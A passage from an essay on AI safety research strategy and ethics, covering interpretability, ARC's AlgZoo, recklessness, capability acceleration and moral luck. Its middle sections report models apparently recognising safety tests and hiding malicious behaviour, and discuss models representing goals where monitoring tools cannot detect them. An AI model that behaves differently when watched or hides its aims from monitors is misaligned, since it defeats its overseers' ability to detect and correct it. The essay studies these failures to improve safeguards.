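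Neither argument settles how a researcher should spend her time. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity paid off, but Newton also spent years on alchemy, which did not. Small steps may produce most progress, as Shah claims, simply because most researchers take them. If 95% of researchers worked in small steps and produced 80% of all progress, the other 5% would produce 20%, nearly five times as much per person. Choosing between the two approaches requires knowing how much progress each yields for the same effort, and nobody in the thread offered such a figure.

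A later result suggests that the two ways of working are easier to combine than the exchange implies. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a tool for reading a model's unspoken reasoning in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from a neuroscience theory about which information in the brain is available for speech and deliberate thought, and asked whether language models contain anything similar. The tool then proved useful in safety audits. Ngo could cite this as curiosity leading to a practical result, but it also fits DeepMind's advice to explore freely and then test the findings on a task. Lindsey, who worked on the paper, had already told the DeepMind team that he finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

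#### What Ngo and Shah really disagreed about

Ngo complained that AI safety researchers had a "marginalist" mindset, but later regretted the word because it mixed up two complaints. The first is that too many people do work whose main effect is to persuade politicians and company leaders. The second is that those who do try to make models safer rely too much on engineering and too little on science. By science he means work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance that a solution would work. Shah replied that much of what Ngo calls engineering is what most people would call science.

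These labels reflected a disagreement about whether small steps help at all. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations almost the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good. He is unsure whether most of the rest is helpful, harmful or neutral on balance. Shah expects the engineering work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially, although he accepts that any part of it could backfire.

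Shah also relied on the idea that in many complex situations the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the standard S-shaped curve, an improvement that raised a 50% chance of success to 62% would raise a 1% chance only to 1.6%. Small steps are therefore worth much more to someone who thinks the effort is about as likely to succeed as to fail than to someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain. Shah had assumed that Ngo was a pessimist, and was surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. So they disagree less about how hard the problem is than about whether researchers can tell which small steps help.

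### Whether progress shows early

The DeepMind team aims for its exploratory projects to show promise within about two weeks, and advises researchers who have found no proxy task by then to extend the work at most once. This unusually early deadline limits the time spent on bad ideas, but it could end many good ones if they take months to show promise. The team allows more time for research that needs it, and believes that people in its field more often persist too long than give up too soon.

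Ambitious research needs a test that suits its longer timescale. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded to the dispute by publishing such a test, *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on networks that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
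|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

ARC holds that an explanation of a network should let someone calculate its accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and worked out what the network does in each. They calculated that it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, which closely matched its measured error rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to reach that precision. But the number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper, so this approach soon becomes unworkable. For the 32-parameter network, they had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

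An explanation must also pass a stricter test to count as full understanding. The coincidences it leaves unexplained, measured in bits, should total no more than the bits of selection that training applied to the network. A coincidence with a one in 2,048 chance counts as 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. For the smallest network, the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparisons in four of the regions, and 22 for two near-equalities in the others.

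The researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network do. One, for example, tracks the largest number before the latest one. Using the same idea, they built a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. Most people would call that understanding, but it did not let the researchers calculate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does. Testing on 10,000 random lists gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC has challenged other researchers to match such estimates using the same amount of computation. ARC would consider success on most of its larger networks a major breakthrough.

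The main reason to calculate a model's behavior from its structure, rather than measure it, is that measurement misses rare failures. If a model did something disastrous once in a billion uses, 10,000 tests would almost certainly not reveal it, but a calculation might.

AlgZoo gives some support to each side. Gao is right that researchers can measure progress toward full understanding without waiting for a complete theory, in this case on a series of increasingly large networks. However, the measurements also show how much work remains. A language model with ten billion parameters is over 20 million times the size of the network that ARC could not fully explain in January. The difficulty need not grow in proportion, since ARC is looking for an automatic method that would work without a person studying each neuron. Still, these results give anyone who hoped for a full explanation of a large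 model within a few years reason to think it less likely.

### How much time is left

Google DeepMind wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years. It particularly values work that could help if artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, arrives in two to five years, because it thinks those cases are the most important to influence. Another commenter on Gao's post looks further ahead, calling an ambitious agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

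Suppose an attempt to fully understand neural networks would take ten more years and have a 20% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives first. The chance of success in time is then 10%. If AI assistants could cut the work to four years, and the chance that dangerous AI arrives within four years is 30%, the chance of success in time rises to 14%. But assistants able to do most of the research would probably also speed up the development of dangerous AI. If they raised the chance that it arrives within four years to 50%, the chance of success in time would fall back to 10%.

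*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, proposes automating the work of understanding networks. Researchers would train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another network, such as predicting that network's behaviour from its activations. In the version already built, one part of the assistant reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a second part receives only the list and answers questions from it. The assistant could in principle learn far more about a network than a person could remember, which partly answers the objection that no human mind can hold it all. But people would then have to trust the assistant, and Yogesh warns that AI systems that describe another model's activations can make things up.

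How far automation helps will depend on whether people can check the results as easily as software checked the proofs in the Erdős test. For ARC's challenge they largely can, because a computer can compare each calculated accuracy with the true one, so AI systems could attempt it many times with little human labour. No such test exists for written explanations of why a large model behaved suspiciously, and experts would need to examine each one. Automation may therefore speed up the ambitious work that ARC has made precise sooner than it speeds up looser kinds of explanation.

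### Whether partial understanding is enough

The best recent evidence that partial understanding can be useful is a tool that Gurnee and colleagues built. For each layer of a model, they measured how a small change in the activations affects what the model is likely to output, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. The tool uses this average to convert any activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, even if it never outputs them. They use the name "J-space" for the patterns that the tool finds.

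In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in these lists, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the corresponding patterns, previously hidden malicious behaviour sometimes appeared. This agrees with the steering result on Sonnet 4.5, although side effects are possible here too. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". Nanda replicated some of the paper's findings on a model with public parameters.

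Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance of the activations in any layer. Even this small share may carry much of what matters for safety. Anthropic reports that a model deprived of its J-space still converses normally and recalls simple facts, but loses its higher-order abilities. A dangerous plan that requires several steps of reasoning therefore has a fair chance of passing partly through the J-space.

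The basic version of the tool finds only concepts that correspond to single units of the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues believe that it captures only part of the underlying structure. Dehaene and Naccache also point to earlier work in which a language model's description of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it used. They suspect that the J-space has a similar blind spot. If so, a list of words may show what a model has concluded but not how it reached that conclusion.

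*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* accepts such limits and treats interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and a tool for reading activations misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of dangerous models get past both. But if the tests also miss every model that the tool misses, 20% get past both, and the tests catch nothing that the tool doesn't already catch.

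Supporters of the ambitious goal worry most that if developers keep changing a model until such tools no longer find suspicious words, the model may keep the same aims but represent them where the tools can't detect them. The commenter on Gao's post who took the ten-year view thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. The commenter argues that ambitious methods may be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the problem rather than its visible signs. Researchers could test this worry by deliberately giving a model a hidden goal, training it until the tools no longer find the goal, and then checking whether the model still pursues it.

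## When an ambitious project wrongs other people

A researcher can choose the worse of two projects, even carelessly, without wronging anyone else. The blame is more serious when her choice harms other people, who may lose money or years they entrusted to her, or suffer from research they had never heard of. Critics sometimes call ambitious work reckless, a word with a fairly exact meaning.

### Recklessness and the chance of failure

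A person is reckless if they knowingly impose an unjustified risk on someone. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal law, says a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and requires that doing so be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but didn't is negligent. Research rarely comes close to being criminal, but the distinction between recklessness and negligence is also useful for assigning ordinary blame.

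The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's official reporter, in which a surgeon performs an operation that she knows is very likely to kill the patient. She isn't reckless, because she reasonably thinks he has no safer chance. If he would certainly die without the operation and has a 10% chance of surviving it, the operation improves his chance of survival even though it will probably fail. A driver who reads a message at the wheel is far less likely to kill anyone, but she is reckless because the message could have waited.

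A low chance of success doesn't by itself make a project reckless. The five-year ambitious plan fails 95% of the time, but its failure leaves outsiders no worse off. The chance of success starts to matter morally once a project endangers other people, because an unlikely benefit justifies less danger than a likely one. The Hawaii commentary acknowledges that no formula settles how much danger is too much, and leaves the final judgement to the jury.

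### Other people's money and careers

Informed consent removes most of a funder's grounds for complaint. A funder who knows that a project has a 5% chance of success and accepts it has no grievance when it fails. But if the applicant told him the chance was 20%, he has a grievance even if the project succeeds, because she misled him about the risk. If success is worth 60 units, the 20% figure makes the project look worth 12 units when it is worth 3, so he might choose it over a rival project worth 8, giving the rival applicant a complaint as well.

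Besides an honest estimate, the researcher owes the funder an explanation of what would count as success and what result would make her stop. She also owes him updates as the project goes on. If an important test fails and she doesn't tell him, the consent he gave in the first year doesn't cover the fourth.

The custom of exaggerating a project's chances rewards whoever exaggerates most, because funders can't know how much each applicant has exaggerated. Its best defence is that if all applicants multiply their chances by four and funders divide by four, nobody is deceived, and an honest applicant who writes 5% will seem to mean about 1%. But she can protect herself better by giving the reasons for her estimate, which a funder can check. The commenter in Braun's thread who criticised mechanistic interpretability also wished that its researchers had been much more careful in their claims about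 progress toward ambitious goals. If that criticism is fair, it would apply even if the goal had been a good one, because it concerns what the researchers told other people.

Junior colleagues need more protection than funders do. If an adviser gives five students independent projects that each have a 5% chance of success, he has a 23% chance that at least one succeeds, but each student still has only a 5% chance. The students also depend on him for advice, references and often pay, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they accept the risk. He should tell them what became of earlier students, what they could publish if the main idea failed, and who else would hire them for the skills they would learn. He could also give each of them a second project that will probably work.

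One can object that students are adults, and that steering them away from ambitious goals would reserve such goals for people with secure jobs. This is a good reason for advisers to inform students and let them choose, but it doesn't oblige anyone to urge beginners toward long shots. Even *Dan Braun's Shortform* encourages narrow research, especially for new researchers, as long as they know they are doing it and why.

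### Drawing people away from better work

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. The same commenter suspects that this was bad for AI safety overall. Whether it was depends on what those people would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 people each produced 1 unit of value in interpretability and could have produced 1.5 in other safety work. If all of them would otherwise have done that other work, AI safety lost 50 units. But some people joined because they found interpretability fascinating, and might otherwise have worked on something unrelated to safety. If only 40 would have done other safety work, they would have produced 60 units, so interpretability added 40. In this example, the growth was bad for AI safety only if more than two thirds would have done other safety work.

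Even if the claim is true, it is hard to say whom the researchers wronged. People who might have benefited from better research had no right to any particular person's career. If failing to do the most valuable work were a wrong, nearly everyone would be guilty, including every engineer who never considered AI safety. It would be strange to blame someone who took a pay cut to help, but helped inefficiently, more than someone who didn't try.

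A serious argument on the other side starts with a rescue. Nobody has to swim out in a storm to save two drowning children, but a swimmer who goes out anyway and could bring back both as easily as one does wrong by bringing back only one. Likewise, a researcher who has decided to devote her career to safety may be obliged to do it well. This argument works when the better option requires no greater sacrifice from her and she knows it is better. Few interpretability researchers were in that position, because they disagreed with their critics about which work was better, and many had skills that suited one kind of research much more than another.

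Passing up a better use of resources can wrong other people when someone has taken on a duty to use those resources well. For example, a charity's research director fails the donors who trusted her if she keeps thirty people on a project because she enjoys it, even though she no longer believes in it. People who recruit others also carry more responsibility than the recruits, because the recruits usually know less about the alternatives.

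### Harm to people outside the project

People outside a research project don't consent to its side effects, and usually can't. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* therefore proposes that a common method of ranking problems, by how neglected, large and solvable they are, should also consider the chance that progress would do harm. One of the post's examples is a plan to train AI systems on signals from human brains, which might teach a system to produce those signals by any means it could find. In the cost-effectiveness model that the post quotes, the default harm is 30% as large as the default benefit and less than half as likely, so the average effect is good. But nearly all the model's risk-averse weightings made it negative.

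#### Speeding up AI

The most common charge is that safety research also makes AI systems more capable. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* calls it obvious that mechanistic interpretability will speed up capabilities more than safety. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* suggests this could happen without any single identifiable discovery, because such work has shaped how a great many people think about deep learning and has probably improved the decisions of those building more capable systems. The commenter compares it to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a favourite textbook of many leading machine-learning researchers, whose influence is surely real but hard to trace to any particular result.

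This kind of harm counts more heavily against ambitious projects than modest ones, because the work itself may cause it even if the project fails, while the benefit depends on success. Suppose a project would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point if it succeeded, but its publications would add 0.1 points either way by bringing powerful systems closer. At a 5% chance of success, the expected reduction is 0.05 points, half the increase from the publications. The project would need a better than 10% chance of success to do more good than harm on average.

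The researcher can reply that somebody else would soon have published the same findings, so she has only brought them forward by, say, six months. She can also keep the most dangerous findings private while sharing the rest with people who work on safety. Both replies are good, but she shouldn't judge their strength by herself. If ten groups make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Consulting the other groups first would catch many of these errors.

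A researcher is reckless if she believes her work will probably do more harm than good and continues because it is interesting. A researcher who considers the danger carefully and reaches a debatable conclusion isn't reckless, even if she turns out to be wrong. Someone in the field who has never considered the danger is closer to negligent, since the warnings are easy to find.

#### False assurance

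A safety tool can do harm by making people less careful. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a company's existing safeguards prevent disaster with 90% of dangerous models, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster per model. A new interpretability tool detects 80% of dangerous models, and the company never releases a model that the tool flags. If the company keeps its safeguards and the two work independently, the chance of disaster falls to 0.2%. If it drops the safeguards because it thinks the tool has made them unnecessary, the chance rises to 2%, even though the tool still detects 80% of dangerous models.

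The company is mainly to blame for dropping the safeguards. But a researcher who called the tool a guarantee, knowing it missed a fifth of dangerous models, shares the blame. Her best defence is to have prominently published the miss rate and the conditions under which she measured it. Even a perfect tool might not prevent every failure. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* imagines people coming to treat an AI as an expert they ought to obey, which could happen even if interpretability were complete and the AI passed every test.

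#### Fixing the problems people can see

Company leaders and governments understand some dangers more easily than others. Solving an obvious problem may remove the only thing delaying a release while a subtler problem remains, in which case good technical work makes the outcome worse.

However, the company might release the system even if the visible problem isn't fixed. Suppose the visible problem would cause a disaster 40% of the time and the hidden one, independently, 30% of the time. If the company releases the system with both problems, the chance of disaster is 58%. If only the visible problem is fixed, the chance is 30%. But if the company would otherwise have waited and found the hidden problem, fixing the visible one raises the chance from zero to 30%. So the fix lowers the overall risk if the company is more than about 52% likely to release the system without it. A researcher doesn't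 control that decision, but she can use the company's record to judge how likely a release is, and she can describe the hidden problem publicly when she announces the fix.

### Almost giving an AI human values

In most ambitious research, coming close to the goal is no worse than getting nowhere. Ambitious value alignment, which means making an AI's goals match human values as closely as possible, in all their detail, may be an exception. A less demanding aim is to prevent catastrophic accidents, for example by building systems that carry out limited tasks and pursue nothing else.

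An AI that cared nothing for people might kill everyone, while one with almost the right values might keep people alive but get something essential wrong and leave them to suffer on an enormous scale. A small error can be enough to cause this kind of failure. In 2019, OpenAI researchers who were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it produced the sexually explicit text that raters had marked lowest, which it could do because it had learned from the ratings what people did not want. Another AI could also extort an AI that cares about people by threatening to harm them, whereas an indifferent AI would have no reason to give in.

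Suppose human extinction counts as 0, an AI with the right values as 100, and a terrible near miss as −1,000. Suppose also that an attempt to match human values has a 10% chance of success, as does an attempt to build a limited system worth 60. If near misses were impossible, the first attempt would be worth 10 and the second 6. A 0.4% chance of a near miss in the first attempt makes them equal, and above 1% the first attempt is worse than extinction. These thresholds depend heavily on the −1,000. If a near miss counted as −100 instead, it would take a 4% chance of one to make the two attempts equal.

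Defenders of research on human values can say that it includes finding out whether anyone should build such an AI, and that it may end with a recommendation against building one. Much of the existing work aims at understanding the problem and is far from producing a method for controlling a powerful system. Thinking about sign errors in advance is also surely better than waiting for one. A team that studies the rules of a new board game for an hour may form some bad plans, but it will usually beat a team that hasn't studied them.

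Critics answer that today's understanding will help whoever builds the system, and that there may be no agreement by then on whether to stop. They sometimes also claim that the consequences are too uncertain for anyone to tell whether the research is good or bad on balance. That seems too strong, because the same could be said of almost any action, even putting out a fire. The near-miss argument is better because it concerns a specific way the work could go wrong. A researcher can respond to it directly, for example by designing systems in which a reversed sign would produce inaction. She would be at fault if she knew of the danger and still counted every step closer to human values as an improvement.

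### Two researchers who make the same choice

Suppose Ana and Ben each take on a project with a 5% chance of success, and they are equally informed, careful and honest. Ana succeeds and Ben doesn't. Many people will admire her judgement and question his. Philosophers call it moral luck when someone's moral standing properly depends on things outside her control, and they disagree about whether it exists.

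Bernard Williams, who coined the term, imagined a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that Williams thought success would give the painter a basis for thinking he had been justified. He would be unjustified if he painted and proved to lack the talent, but would merely lack a justification if he drowned on the way, because his project would never have been tested. Ben's case could differ in the same way, depending on whether his idea was wrong or a fire destroyed his laboratory. Williams thought that the painter's family, who had not agreed to the gamble that harmed them, would not have to stop complaining if he succeeded.

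The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives the natural objection that Gauguin's choice was already reasonable or unreasonable when he made it. If he had never painted and simply felt he had greatness in him, he chose badly, however good his paintings turned out to be. The philosopher Susan Mendus thinks even if Gauguin had failed, he would have had reason to consider the attempt worthwhile, because art is valuable.

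Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, accepts that we can judge a decision by what the person could know at the time, but thinks another judgment has to wait for the result. He cites the Decembrists, who persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825. They would have been heroes if they had succeeded, but they failed and so bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments of the soldiers who had followed them. By this reasoning, Ben would be more to blame than Ana if both had persuaded students to join them. Nagel doesn't think that results can excuse everything, since some acts are too risky for any outcome to make them right. He also sees the appeal of the opposite view, that people can be blamed only for what they control, and he finds no satisfactory way to reconcile the two.

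Michael Zimmerman separates how much a person is responsible for from how responsible she is. This distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), fits the case of Ana and Ben better. Ana is responsible for a discovery and Ben isn't, so people can reasonably thank her, give her a prize and use her result. Neither deserves more praise than the other for the choice itself. If each had instead carelessly released a dangerous method, and criminals had happened to use only Ben's, he would be responsible for more harm but no more careless than Ana.

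Susan Wolf describes an unnamed virtue of taking more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice demands. Even if Ben told his students the truth about the odds, it would be decent of him to help them find new positions afterwards, and cold to remind them that they had agreed to the risk.

People seldom know whether two researchers were equally careful, so results also serve as evidence of judgement. Suppose half of those who attempt such projects have good judgement and succeed 10% of the time, while the rest succeed 2% of the time. A success raises the chance that someone has good judgement from 50% to 83%, while a failure lowers it only to 48%. It is therefore fair to think better of Ana because she succeeded, but there is hardly any reason to think worse of Ben because he failed.

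People tend to read too much into bad results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kneer and Machery found that people who compared two cases with different outcomes mostly judged the agents equally blameworthy. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed he had been more negligent. Anyone judging a failed project could make the same comparison by asking what she would think of the same decision if it had worked.

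### Thanking people whose work failed

Braun helps to correct for this bias by thanking people whose ambitious safety work failed. He had planned to list them, but became uncomfortable including some and leaving out others without a closer analysis. He later distinguished two groups he had treated as one: people who give up money and credibility for work they think is valuable, whether or not it is ambitious, and people who try to solve fundamental problems.

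Hardly anyone would object to thanking the first group. Thanking people for attempting fundamental problems is more disputable, because praise also encourages others to attempt them. The commenter who wanted thanks to go only to bets that were good given what was known at the time gave the Alignment Research Center's work as an example. The same commenter was glad that people had tried agent foundations in its early days, but saw little reason to encourage more of it now. Holding both views is sensible because the first few attempts at an untested approach teach more than later ones.

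Braun thanks people for the positive expected value of their efforts, but he includes work that many others could see would lead nowhere. If those others were right, the work had little expected value unless its by-products were useful. He could avoid this inconsistency by saying that he honours such people for their courage alone, but that would give nobody a reason to follow their example.

Other replies doubted that ambition is the right thing to praise. One person thought that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because it makes people less open to interesting directions they can't yet see how to scale up. This person would rather encourage creative and beautiful work. Another pointed out that people can't pay their rent with appreciation.

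Braun's exception for work that was likely to be harmful uses the wrong test. A project with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe is unlikely to do harm, but it may still be reckless if its potential benefits are small. The surgeon's operation is very likely to kill the patient, yet she deserves thanks for attempting it. The exception would be better if it covered people who knowingly exposed others to unjustified risks, however small the chance of harm.

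It is hard to judge which bets were good when they were made once everyone knows the results. It would be easier if researchers recorded their estimated chances of success and their reasons at the start, as they should for their funders anyway. A field could then honour a well-judged attempt when it begins, or at a fixed date, without waiting to see whether it succeeds.

### When caution is a fault

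If people blame visible failures more than missed opportunities, everyone has a selfish reason to be cautious. A surgeon who refuses an operation with a 10% chance of working, to protect her success rate, leaves the patient to die. If he wanted the operation, she has wronged him, because she owed him her best judgement about his interests and put her own first.

Funders can be at fault in the same way. Suppose an official must choose between a grant with an 80% chance of producing 1 unit of public benefit and one with a 5% chance of producing 100. She correctly estimates their expected values at 0.8 and 5, but chooses the first because a failed grant might embarrass her. She is then using money that isn't hers to protect her reputation. If she chose it because she thought the public would want her to avoid the gamble, she might be mistaken, but her reason would at least concern the public.

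If an independent researcher wrongs nobody by choosing an overambitious goal over more useful work, she also wrongs nobody by choosing an unambitious one. She may miss her best opportunity, but she is free to do so unless she has promised her time to someone. She does become responsible when her caution leaves other people in danger. If she finds a serious flaw in a widely used safety method and keeps silent because publishing might slightly help developers build more capable systems, she leaves everyone who relies on that method exposed to a risk they don't know about. She then has to justify her silence as carefully as she would have to justify publishing.
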